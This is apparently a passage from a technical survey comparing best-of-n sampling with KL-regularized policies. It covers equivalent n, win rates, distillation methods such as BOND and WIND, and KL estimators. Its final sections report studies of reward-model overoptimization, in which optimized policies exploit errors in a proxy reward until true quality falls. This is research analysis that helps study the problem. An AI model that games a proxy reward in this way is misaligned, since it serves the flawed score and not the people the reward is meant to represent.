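When answers can repeat, the identity needs a correction. The difference F^n − G^n factors into (F − G) × (F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)G + … + G^(n−1)), where F − G is the answer's reference probability. The sum in the second bracket equals F^(n−1) times an extra factor between 1 and n. Sessa and colleagues absorb this extra factor into the reward as a term of at most ln n/(n − 1), and report that the term made no significant difference in their experiments. That is plausible for long texts, where the extra factor is close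 to n for nearly every answer and cancels when the probabilities are renormalized. It matters much more in the three-answer example, where tilting by the log-quantile alone with n = 10 would give probabilities of 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02 instead of 0.35, 0.56 and 0.10.

A logarithm is much steeper near zero than near one. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the log-quantile by 0.69, but moving from the 98th to the 99th raises it by only 0.01. Best-of-n therefore does far more to avoid bad answers than to distinguish between good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the log-quantile harder to exploit than an ordinary reward. They also use the identity to train models.

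When best-of-n selection is repeated, the values of n multiply. Running best-of-4 on a policy that already behaves like best-of-4 gives best-of-16, because (u^4)^4 = u^16. Each round moves the policy 0.64 nats from the previous one, for a total of 1.27, but the final policy is 1.84 nats from the original. Adding up the KL between successive checkpoints would therefore underestimate the selection in this case.

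### Ranks and score sizes

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, whereas tilting depends on their size. If the third answer's reward in the running example were 4 instead of 2, best-of-10 would return it just as often, but its probability under the tilted policy at β = 0.5 would rise from 26% to 95%.

At β = 0.504, the tilted policy has the same KL as best-of-10, 0.90 nats. Its mean reward is higher, 0.82 against 0.75, because no policy with the same KL can have a higher mean reward than the tilted policy. But best-of-10 has a higher win rate against the reference policy, 78% against 74%, counting ties as half a win.

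With many possible answers and normally distributed rewards, the difference in mean reward between best-of-n and the tilted policy with the same KL is modest. Best-of-16 has a KL of about 1.84 nats and raises the mean by 1.77 standard deviations. The tilted policy raises it by √(2 × 1.84) ≈ 1.92 standard deviations, so best-of-16 gets about 92% of the gain possible at that KL.

Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest win rate at each KL. A policy's win rate is the average quantile of its answers, so maximizing it under a KL limit is the standard KL-regularized problem with the quantile u as the reward. The solution tilts by exp(c × u) for some constant c, while best-of-n uses log u in place of u. The two tilts are almost the same near u = 1, where best-of-n puts nearly all its probability when n is large. The difference in win rate is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7%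 of comparisons and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. At n = 16, the difference is about 0.01 percentage points.

The best-of-n and KL-regularized distributions can still differ when their KL divergences match. Beirami and colleagues plot both methods for a model with three answers, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The methods produce quite different policies but nearly the same win rate at a given KL.

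The choice between mean reward and win rate depends on what the scores mean. Gui and colleagues favour win rate because the preferences they consider show only which answer is better, so any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order fits equally well. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also regards win rate as often the more natural goal, and finds that among methods that only sample and score answers, best-of-n is essentially optimal for win rate but not for mean reward. When the size of a score is meaningful, such as the amount of money a plan would save, mean reward seems the better measure, and best-of-n achieves less of it than is possible.

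The result of Gui and colleagues also implies that no policy with a given KL can have a win rate much above that of best-of-n at its equivalent n. For a KL of 3 nats, the maximum win rate is about 98.2%. This limit holds even if answers repeat, as long as ties count as half a win. Equivalent n is therefore an estimate of the most selection a policy could achieve with a given KL, and finding out how much it did achieve requires measuring its win rate as well.

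### Convergence for long answers

Under strong assumptions, the distributions themselves also become similar for long answers. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, start with a version of the earlier shortfall result. If a policy's KL from the reference is no larger than the tilted policy's, then its KL from the tilted policy is at most its shortfall in mean reward divided by β. In the three-answer example, the shortfall is 0.075 and β is 0.504, so the bound is 0.15 nats, which is exactly best-of-10's KL from the tilted policy.

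They then consider answers of m tokens, with each token drawn independently from the same distribution and the reward equal to the sum of the tokens' scores, so only the token frequencies matter. The probability that a random answer has a given set of frequencies is roughly exp(−m × d), where d is the KL between those frequencies and the reference policy's token probabilities. Drawing exp(m × δ) answers therefore turns up frequencies with a KL of up to δ, but hardly ever more. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring frequencies within that limit, which match the tilted policy's token probabilities. As answers get longer, the KL between the two methods' distributions, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero.

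The number of draws must grow exponentially with answer length for this to work. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 draws, and a 500-token answer needs more than 10^21. The result concerns the KL per token, so the total KL over a whole answer need not go to zero.

Yang and colleagues also computed the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy for randomly generated distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 outcomes, it never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. These results are encouraging, but they may not hold for a reward model, whose scores are not random.

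*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the convergence result to sequences in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text. This removes the least realistic assumption, that tokens are independent of each other. The result still requires the reward to be a sum of local scores, which suits a penalty on repeated words much better than a judgment of whether a proof is correct, since a single wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

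Balasundaram and Rameshwar also find that, if no two answers have the same reward, the two methods give a single output exactly the same distribution in only one case. The rewards must have a maximum b, and the probability that a reference answer scores at most r must be exp((r − b)/(β(n − 1))) for every r up to b. This means the raw reward must already be a log-quantile, apart from a shift and a change of scale. There is no reason to expect this of a reward model, so with graded scores an exact match would be a coincidence.

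### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n answers as usual, then choosing one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). This approaches ordinary best-of-n as β goes to zero, and a single random draw from the reference policy as β becomes very large. For any fixed β and bounded reward, the distribution of the chosen answer converges to the tilted policy with that β as n grows.

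When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL between the tilted policy and soft best-of-n, averaged over the tilted policy's answers, is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This bound guarantees a KL below 0.01 nats with about 140 draws at β = 0.5 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. A weak penalty requires many draws because the tilted policy may often give answers that the reference policy almost never gives. If the reward is a sum over independent tokens, the required n also grows exponentially with answer length.

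One example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* has three outcomes with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n gets clearly less reward than is possible at its KL until n reaches about 50, while the soft version stays close to the optimum if β is chosen to suit n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution and returns the best answer, which also gets nearly the highest possible reward at each KL.

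### An exact match for accept/reject verifiers

With a verifier that only accepts or rejects, ordinary best-of-n matches a tilted policy exactly if it breaks ties at random. The single case that Balasundaram and Rameshwar found doesn't rule this out, because they assume distinct rewards, whereas a verifier gives every correct answer the same reward.

Let s be the reference policy's success rate on a prompt. The policy is then a mixture of its distribution over correct answers, with weight s, and its distribution over incorrect answers, with weight 1 − s.

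Tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded answers unchanged. It therefore changes only the weights of the two distributions in the mixture.

Best-of-n also preserves the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct answers and among incorrect ones. If any of the n draws pass, they tie, and best-of-n returns one of them at random. Each passing draw follows the reference policy's distribution over correct answers, so the returned answer does too. If none pass, which happens with probability (1 − s)^n when each draw passes with probability s, the returned answer follows the reference policy's distribution over incorrect answers.

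Two mixtures of the same two distributions are identical when they have the same success rate. So for every n above 1, some β makes the tilted policy identical to best-of-n. We can find it by setting exp(1/β) equal to the odds of success under best-of-n divided by the odds under the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy succeeds 5% of the time. Best-of-16 fails with probability 0.95^16, or 0.44, so it succeeds 56% of the time. This raises the odds of success from 0.053 to 1.27, a factor of about 24. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the KL-regularized policy multiplies the odds by exp(1/β), so it matches best-of-16 when β = 1/ln 24, or 0.31. Both policies are then 1.01 nats from the reference. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.84 nats because it assumes that the n draws all have different scores.

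Returning the first accepted draw works as well as choosing one at random, but returning the shortest one doesn't, because length then acts as a second reward. A fixed ranking of the correct answers would also break the match, since best-of-n would concentrate on the top-ranked answer as n grew.

A program could instead keep sampling until the verifier accepts, which gives Dymetman's filtered model. At a 5% success rate, this takes 20 draws on average and has a KL of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Beirami and colleagues study the same procedure for graded scores, accepting a sample when its score passes a threshold. For the same win rate, this uses less computation than best-of-n but has a higher KL. To win 94.1% of comparisons, it needs 8.5 draws on average and has a KL of 2.14 nats, while best-of-n needs 16 draws and has a KL of 1.84 nats.

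The match holds for one prompt at a time. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. In best-of-n, each extra draw multiplies the probability of failure by 1 − s, which is a large reduction on an easy prompt and almost none on a hard one. If we choose β to match best-of-16 at a success rate of 5%, the two methods disagree on harder and easier prompts:

| Reference success rate | Best-of-16 | Tilted policy, β = 0.31 | β needed to match | KL of best-of-16 (nats) |
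|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 56% | 56% | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 99.998% | 96.0% | 0.09 | 0.69 |

The tilted policy does better than best-of-16 on the hard prompt but fails about 2,600 times as often on the easy one. No single β can match one n across prompts with different success rates.

Converting KL to n badly underestimates n here. The three KLs average 0.58 nats, which the formula converts to an equivalent n of just under 4, although the sampler used 16 draws on every prompt. With a verifier, it is better to calculate n from success rates. If a policy raises the success rate on a prompt from s to t, its equivalent n is ln(1 − t)/ln(1 − s). By this measure, the tilted policy in the table is equivalent to best-of-24 on the hardest prompt, best-of-16 on the middle one, and less than best-of-5 on the easiest.

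## Training a model to reproduce best-of-n in one sample

Best-of-n uses a lot of compute, and it is slow because it can't select a winner until every candidate is complete. Distillation avoids both problems by training a model, called the student, to reproduce the output of a procedure that uses more compute. The student can be trained to match the best-of-n distribution itself, whereas ordinary KL-regularized training targets the tilted policy, which usually only resembles best-of-n. Distillation is therefore the most direct test of whether one sample can be as good as the best of n.

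### Forward and backward KL

The forward KL between the best-of-n distribution b and the student's distribution q is KL(b‖q), which averages ln(b(y)/q(y)) over the answers that best-of-n returns. The backward KL, KL(q‖b), averages ln(q(y)/b(y)) over the student's own answers. If the student could represent any distribution, minimizing either one would give q = b.

A real student can't match b exactly, so the choice between forward and backward KL affects what it learns. Suppose best-of-n gives some kind of answer 10% of the time and the student gives it once in a million tries, with all other answers in the same relative proportions for both. The forward KL is 1.06 nats and the backward KL is only 0.11. If the student instead gives 10% of the time an answer that best-of-n gives once in a million tries, the two values swap. Minimizing the forward KL therefore makes the student cover everything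 best-of-n does, but also give some answers that best-of-n would have rejected. A student trained to minimize the backward KL concentrates on the kinds of answer best-of-n gives most often and may drop the rest.

The two losses also need different data. The forward KL needs only samples from best-of-n, while the backward KL needs the probability that best-of-n would produce each of the student's answers, which depends on the answer's quantile.

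### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest procedure draws n answers to each training prompt, keeps the best, and fine-tunes the student to make the winners more likely. The loss is the average of −ln q(y) over the winners, which differs from the forward KL only by a constant and requires no quantiles. According to Gui and colleagues, Meta did something similar for Llama 2 in 2023, repeatedly drawing best-of-n samples and fine-tuning on them.

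In theory this loss has the right minimum, but it has done badly in experiments. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the reference policy, which they attribute to inefficient use of data, since the loss discards the n − 1 losers. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on winners with n between 10 and 600, and the model drifted too far from the reference for the reward it gained. Both failures may occur because the loss makes all of a winning text more likely, even though most of the text has nothing to do with why it won.

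### Learning from the best and the worst answer

Gui and colleagues use the worst of the n answers as well, in a method called BoNBoN. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by n × u^(n−1). Compared with the reference policy, it therefore raises the log odds of the best answer against the worst by (n − 1) × (ln u_best − ln u_worst). Over many draws, ln u_best averages −1/n and ln u_worst averages −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The average rise is then

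(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 1 nat for n = 2 and 18.2 nats for n = 8. The contrastive part of the loss is the squared difference between this number and the student's own rise in log odds. Nobody has to estimate a quantile, because the average is the same for every prompt.

This part of the loss fails by itself because it controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. A student can satisfy it by lowering both probabilities, as long as the worst answer's falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tends to go to very long answers. They prevent this by adding the fine-tuning loss on the winners, weighted so that the two parts contribute about equally.

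Best-of-n only approximately minimizes the contrastive part of the loss, although they present it as the minimizer of both parts. The contrastive loss pulls the rise in log odds toward the same average for every pair, but under best-of-n the rise varies from pair to pair. For n = 2, an unrestricted student minimizes the contrastive loss by reweighting the reference by exp(2u). This student wins 65.7% of comparisons against the reference, while best-of-2 wins 66.7%.

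The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on single replies from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and on summaries of Reddit posts. An off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training answers and also scored the results. In the dialogue task with n = 8, the student won about 85% of comparisons with the reference, where true best-of-8 should win 88.9%. A win rate of 85% corresponds to an n between 5 and 6. Direct preference optimization and a squared-loss variant of it, IPO, reached similar win rates only by changing the model much more, in some runs nearly doubling the average length of an answer.

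### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues minimize the backward KL instead. When answers rarely repeat, it equals

KL(q‖p) − (n − 1) × average of ln u − ln n,

where p is the reference policy and the average runs over the student's answers. This is the KL-regularized objective with the log-quantile as the reward, so an ordinary PPO program can optimize it.

The difficulty is estimating an answer's quantile. Before training, Amini and colleagues draw 200 answers to each prompt from the reference policy, and they estimate an answer's quantile as the share of the 200 that score lower. Because n enters the loss only as a multiplier, raising it requires no further sampling, but it does magnify errors in the estimate. At the 99th percentile, 200 draws give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which for n = 100 becomes an error of about 0.7 nats in the loss. An answer that scores higher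 than all 200 gets the same estimate whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million. An answer that scores higher than none of them has an estimated quantile of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the estimates.

Amini and colleagues checked the estimates on 5,000 prompts by comparing them with estimates from 600 draws. A statistical test found a difference on 1.14% of prompts with 100 draws and on none with 250. But the test compares whole distributions and is not very sensitive to the top few percent, where a student model trained to match best-of-n with a large n needs the most precision.

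In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. They compared many runs of four training methods by plotting win rate and reward against KL. Variational best-of-n produced half of the runs that no other run beat on both axes. True best-of-n sampling did better than any of the trained models, even though the plots used the formula that overstates its KL.

The second experiment trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with n = 100 and a larger reward model as judge. True best-of-100 had the highest win rate and average reward at every sampling temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). The student came closest, clearly beating ordinary KL-regularized PPO at low temperatures but only matching its win rate at high ones. For one post, the reference policy's summary scored 3.1, PPO's 4.6, the student's 6.8 and best-of-100's 9.2. Single examples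 are weak evidence, though, since at a lower temperature the student's summary of the same post scored slightly above best-of-100's.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the target rather than the training. The appendix lists β = 0.05 for both training objectives, and with a log-quantile reward, that target would correspond to best-of-21.

BoNBoN produced only 4 to 7% of the unbeaten runs in these tests, though it had come out well ahead in the tests by Gui and colleagues. Each team's method won in its own experiments, so I wouldn't put much trust in either ranking.

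### BOND

BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, minimizes the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the forward and backward KL. Minimizing the forward term amounts to fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, and minimizing the backward term amounts to a policy-gradient update with the log-quantile as reward. BOND mixes the two because the forward KL alone can leave the student's distribution too broad, while the backward KL alone can make its outputs lose their variety.

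They tested this on XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries, using a T5 model and a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. They estimated quantiles from 16 reference answers per prompt and tried n = 4, 8 and 16. A student trained on an equal mixture of forward and backward KL got close to best-of-n by both measures, while students trained on one KL alone did worse. The mixture raised the reward quantile about as much as the backward KL alone, and more than the forward KL alone. It is hard to say precisely how close the students came, because the evaluation used only 32 samples per prompt, which can't separate answers within the top 3%.

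Sessa and colleagues also tried replacing the 16 samples with a learned model that predicts an answer's quantile from the prompt and the answer. This version needed a single reference answer per prompt at each step and did about as well as the version with 16 samples.

Neither version works well for large n. Each winner for the forward part requires n draws, and errors in the quantiles grow with n, as they do in variational best-of-n.

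### Compounding small rounds

Repeating best-of-n selection avoids the need for a large n. The values of n multiply across rounds, so M rounds of best-of-n give best-of-n^M of the original policy. This is exact, even when answers repeat, as long as a fixed ranking breaks ties.

With n = 2, ten perfect rounds would give the following:

| Rounds | Equivalent to best-of | KL from original (nats) | Win rate against original |
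|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

If each round drew two answers per prompt, the ten rounds would use 20 draws per prompt, whereas direct sampling needs 1,024. But two draws give very little information about any one prompt, so the student has to learn from other prompts what high-scoring answers have in common.

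Shortfalls compound too. If each round achieves the effect of 1.8 draws instead of 2, ten rounds give 1.8^10, or about best-of-357. If the student stops producing an answer in the third round, that answer can't be selected in the fourth.

Model capacity also limits how closely a student can match best-of-n. Best-of-n scores complete answers, but the student must choose each token before the answer is complete. To copy best-of-n exactly, it would have to predict which openings lead to high scores. Suppose a prompt asks for the middle digit of the product of two 20-digit numbers and leaves no room for intermediate steps. A model that guesses at random is right 10% of the time. Best-of-10 with a verifier raises this to 65%, which a student can match in one sample only by learning to multiply.

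In the XSum experiment, students trained to match best-of-n for a fixed n stopped improving, and did so sooner for smaller n. Students trained in repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept improving, with about the same reward quantile at a given KL. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, so the number of rounds takes over the role of β.

The practical version, J-BOND, uses rounds of n = 2 and needs one answer from the student and two from an anchor, a slowly updated copy of the student. Two samples are too few to estimate a quantile, so J-BOND sets the reward to −ln 16 if the student's answer scores below both anchor answers and to 0 otherwise. An answer at the median scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −ln 2, which equals its log-quantile. The match is looser elsewhere. At the 10th percentile the average reward is −2.25 and the log-quantile is −2.30,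 but at the 90th they are −0.03 and −0.11, so J-BOND distinguishes good answers from very good ones even less than best-of-2 does.

Sessa and colleagues ran J-BOND on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. On the larger model, J-BOND got more reward at a given KL than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at each of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. They didn't compare it with best-of-n sampling in these runs. Google used J-BOND to train released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1, toward best-of-n.

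We still can't say what n those models correspond to. The anchor moved a little at every step, at a pace that Sessa and colleagues compare to one full update every 50 steps. If every 50 steps were a perfect round of best-of-2, 1,000 steps would give about best-of-1,000,000, which is hard to believe. The KL did rise linearly during training, as compounding predicts, but compounding also predicts a slope of about 0.69 nats per round after the first few rounds, and a linear rise could have any slope.

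### WIND

Repeating exact best-of-n forever leaves only the highest-scoring answers. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) study this limit and the limit when every round also mixes in some of the reference policy. They prove that the rounds converge to an equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the logarithm of the probability that its answer scores at least as high as the other's, minus a KL penalty for leaving the reference. At equilibrium, neither policy can increase its payoff by changing alone.

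Their method, WIND (for win rate dominance), drops the logarithm. Without a penalty, the equilibrium of the original game also solves the new one, and the difference between the two solutions shrinks exponentially as the penalty weakens. Dropping the logarithm makes estimation much easier because a single comparison between two answers is a noisy but unbiased estimate of a win rate, whereas the logarithm of a noisy estimate is biased. WIND can therefore use two answers per prompt and a squared-error loss, which fits the student's score for an answer to a blend of its current score, the reference policy's score and the result of the comparison.

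Unlike the other methods, WIND has a convergence guarantee, but the guarantee is weak at realistic settings. It assumes that the network can represent each round's target. One term in the bound is 2/β times the judge's largest error, so at β = 0.1 an error of 0.05 in a preference probability allows 1 nat of distance from the equilibrium. At the same β, the largest permitted learning rate shrinks the initial distance by only 1% per round, so a tenfold reduction takes about 230 rounds.

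The experiment ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, WIND scored 77.2%, a variant of J-BOND 76.1%, and SPPO, a related self-play method, 74.9%. GSM8K has about 1,300 problems, so a gap of one point is within the noise. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, WIND scored 8.20, the J-BOND variant 7.78 and SPPO 7.91. SPPO did better on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. WIND also took less time to generate its training data. None of these benchmarks measures how closely the trained model matched best-of-n.

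### Later work

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) later used best-and-worst training to distil best-of-n for live voice conversations, where waiting for complete candidates would make streaming impossible. The procedure finds the model's lowest-scoring turns in real dialogues, samples alternatives, and applies direct preference optimization to the highest- and lowest-scoring alternatives. Its target differs from that of best-of-n because it concentrates on the worst turns, whereas best-of-n would select on every turn.

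Dai and Du point out that one round of distillation is only as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting model. They describe a different approach that still draws n samples at inference and trains the model to generate them. Only one of the n answers has to be good, so the rest can be more varied. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this for code by training on the best reward among k samples.

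### When training pays for itself

The earlier break-even formula, T/(n − 1), left out the compute used for scoring. A fuller estimate includes it, using the compute needed to generate one answer as the unit. Suppose that scoring an answer also takes one unit, because the reward model is as large as the policy, and that a gradient update on an answer takes three, a common rule of thumb. J-BOND generates and scores three answers per prompt and updates on two, which takes 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 units per prompt. With 128 prompts per step, as in the Gemma runs, and an assumed 10,000 steps, training takes about 15.4 million units.

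Best-of-16 takes 32 units per query and the student takes one, so the student saves 31 units per query. Training takes 15.4 million units, so the savings match it after about 500,000 queries. A large chat service would reach that number quickly, while an internal tool with 1,000 queries a day would need 16 months. The break-even point is 2.2 million queries for best-of-4 and 120,000 for best-of-64.

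These figures rest on assumptions that favor training. They assume one successful run, but five trial runs would take five times as much training compute. They also assume that the base model and reward model stay the same, since changing either means training again. Finally, they assume that the student is as good as the sampler it replaces. If a student aimed at best-of-16 performs like best-of-11, it should be compared with best-of-11, which raises the break-even point to 730,000 queries.

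Sampling can also take less compute than a fixed n suggests. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each further sample adds less than the one before, so a program can save much of the compute by stopping early on easy prompts. If it averages four draws where a fixed rule would use 16, with little loss of quality, training should be compared with four draws per query, which puts the break-even point back at 2.2 million queries.

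## Comparing trained policies with best-of-n at equal KL

Distillation trains a policy to reproduce best-of-n, but most reinforcement learning doesn't, so we have to measure how closely an ordinary trained policy resembles best-of-n. The usual experiment compares the rewards of the two at the same KL from the reference policy.

### The procedure

To estimate the KL, an experimenter samples answers from the trained policy on a set of test prompts and averages each answer's log probability under the trained policy minus its log probability under the reference. The matching n is about exp(KL + 1) when answers rarely repeat. The experimenter draws that many reference answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and compares the two sets of answers on proxy reward, gold reward and win rate against the reference policy. Lambert considers such comparisons valid in some contexts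 because the distance between best-of-n and another policy can be measured, even though best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters.

A trained policy gives one point on a plot of reward against KL, and researchers usually want a curve. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes 22 training runs on a task with a known reward, most of them at different penalty settings, with the policy tested every 100 steps. Direct preference optimization got more reward than PPO at the same KL, even when PPO could use the true reward, although both methods have the same objective. A gap between a trained policy and best-of-n may therefore come from the particular training method rather than from training in general.

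At equal KL, a trained policy can beat best-of-n only slightly on win rate under the proxy, because best-of-n is already close to the maximum. The tilted policy has the highest mean proxy reward at a given KL, so a trained policy that gets a lower mean than best-of-n at the same KL is not the tilted policy for that proxy at any β. Theory leaves the comparison on gold reward open, because gold reward depends on which answers each method finds and not only on their proxy scores.

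### Estimating the KL of a trained policy

Best-of-n has a formula for its KL, but a trained policy's KL has to come from samples, and several choices affect the result.

Some researchers report KL per answer and others per token. *Direct Preference Optimization* adds up the KL over the tokens of an answer, while *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) averages it over the states a policy visits, which for a language model means over tokens. A policy that drifts by 0.02 nats per token drifts by 6 nats over a 300-token answer, which corresponds to an equivalent n of about 1,100. Someone who took 0.02 for the KL of the whole answer would conclude that training had barely changed the policy. If answers double in length at the same KL per token, the KL per answer also doubles, but the per-token figure doesn't show it.

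The plain estimator averages the log ratio over sampled answers. It is right on average, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it is noisy and can be negative, which a true KL never is. In the earlier example, the policy gives a good answer three quarters of the time and the reference gives one half the time. The KL is 0.13 nats, but a single sample gives an estimate of either 0.41 or −0.69.

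Many RLHF libraries use a variant that John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds the ratio of the reference probability to the trained probability, minus 1, to each log ratio. The added term averages to zero, and the sum is never negative. In the example above, it cuts the standard deviation of a single sample from 0.48 to 0.10. But Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. The problem is worst when training has almost eliminated an answer the reference often gives. Suppose the reference gives one answer half the time, the trained policy gives it once in a million tries, and the other answers keep their relative probabilities. The true KL is 0.69 nats. Schulman's estimator returns 0.19 on nearly every sample and about 500,000 on the one in a million that contains the rare answer, so the estimate from any realistic number of samples is far too low. The plain estimator returns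 0.69 almost every time.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, based on a standard technique called Rao–Blackwellization. Both models give probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a sampled answer. The estimator uses these to calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, instead of looking only at the token that was sampled, and adds up the results along the answer. It is unbiased, its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's, and it needs no additional computation. In tests, it gave the most stable estimates of the methods compared for the KL between a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning for positive movie reviews. Training with the matching estimate of the gradient also made runs more consistent, and more of the resulting models had the best reward for their KL.

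The noise is worse for longer answers. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) notes that an answer's log ratio is a sum over tokens whose variance grows with the number of tokens, which is a serious problem for long reasoning traces. If each token independently contributes a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the standard deviation for the whole answer is 3 nats at 100 tokens and 30 nats at 10,000. Reducing the standard error to half a nat takes 36 of the short answers or 3,600 of the long ones, and an error of that size still changes the equivalent n by a factor of 1.65.

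The choice of prompts matters because best-of-n has about the same KL on every prompt if answers rarely repeat, while a trained policy may barely change on some prompts and change a lot on others. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with the same spread on every prompt, and training gets the highest possible reward for its KL on each one. A policy with a KL of 1 nat on half the prompts and 9 nats on the other half gains 2.83 standard deviations of reward on average, while a policy with a KL of 5 nats on every prompt gains 3.16. The uneven policy looks about a tenth less efficient at the same average KL, even though it is optimal for its KL on each prompt.

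### The founding experiment

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes an early comparison of best-of-n sampling from a 1.3-billion-parameter summarization model, with n up to 2,048, and PPO policies trained at various penalty strengths. At the same average reward, human labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had a higher KL from the starting model.

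Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this observation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Fitting curves to gold reward would have taken far too many human judgments, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the prompts were general instructions of the kind people give a chat model.

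With both methods, gold reward first rose and then fell as KL increased. Gao and colleagues describe this with two fitted curves, in which d is the square root of the KL:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the methods and can vary with the proxy. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how fast errors in the proxy reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. So for any coefficients, the fitted decline from peak to zero is longer for PPO, relative to the KL at its peak.

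Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The curve's predictions held over the larger range. The PPO curve has weaker support. It extrapolated reasonably well from low KLs to higher ones, but its slope is infinite at zero KL, so it can't be right for policies that have barely moved from their starting point.

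With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly, and the coefficient *b* changed smoothly with proxy size. For PPO, the same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

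PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and also to reach the same amount of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas each PPO step starts from the result of the previous one, so its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO's lower reward at the same KL shows that it used KL less efficiently than best-of-n. Quadratic growth alone doesn't show inefficiency, because with normally distributed rewards the tilted policy's KL also grows with the square of 1/β, while its reward grows in proportion to 1/β.

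The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. A reader who saw only the plots against KL might well conclude that best-of-n could find the better policy.

These are averages, and results on single prompts are much less smooth. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes that the gold model scored low, and best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes. The gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48. The gold model stands in for human judgment in these experiments, but it also makes errors, and a proxy trained on its labels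 may share them.

Later work on overoptimization kept much of this procedure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also uses a formula for the KL of best-of-n and calculates the KL of PPO separately, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall of gold reward under standard PPO.

### What the missing KL penalty means for the result

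Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their PPO runs except in one experiment on the penalty itself. A policy trained without a penalty isn't necessarily a tilted policy for any β, so most of these runs don't test the tilted policy.

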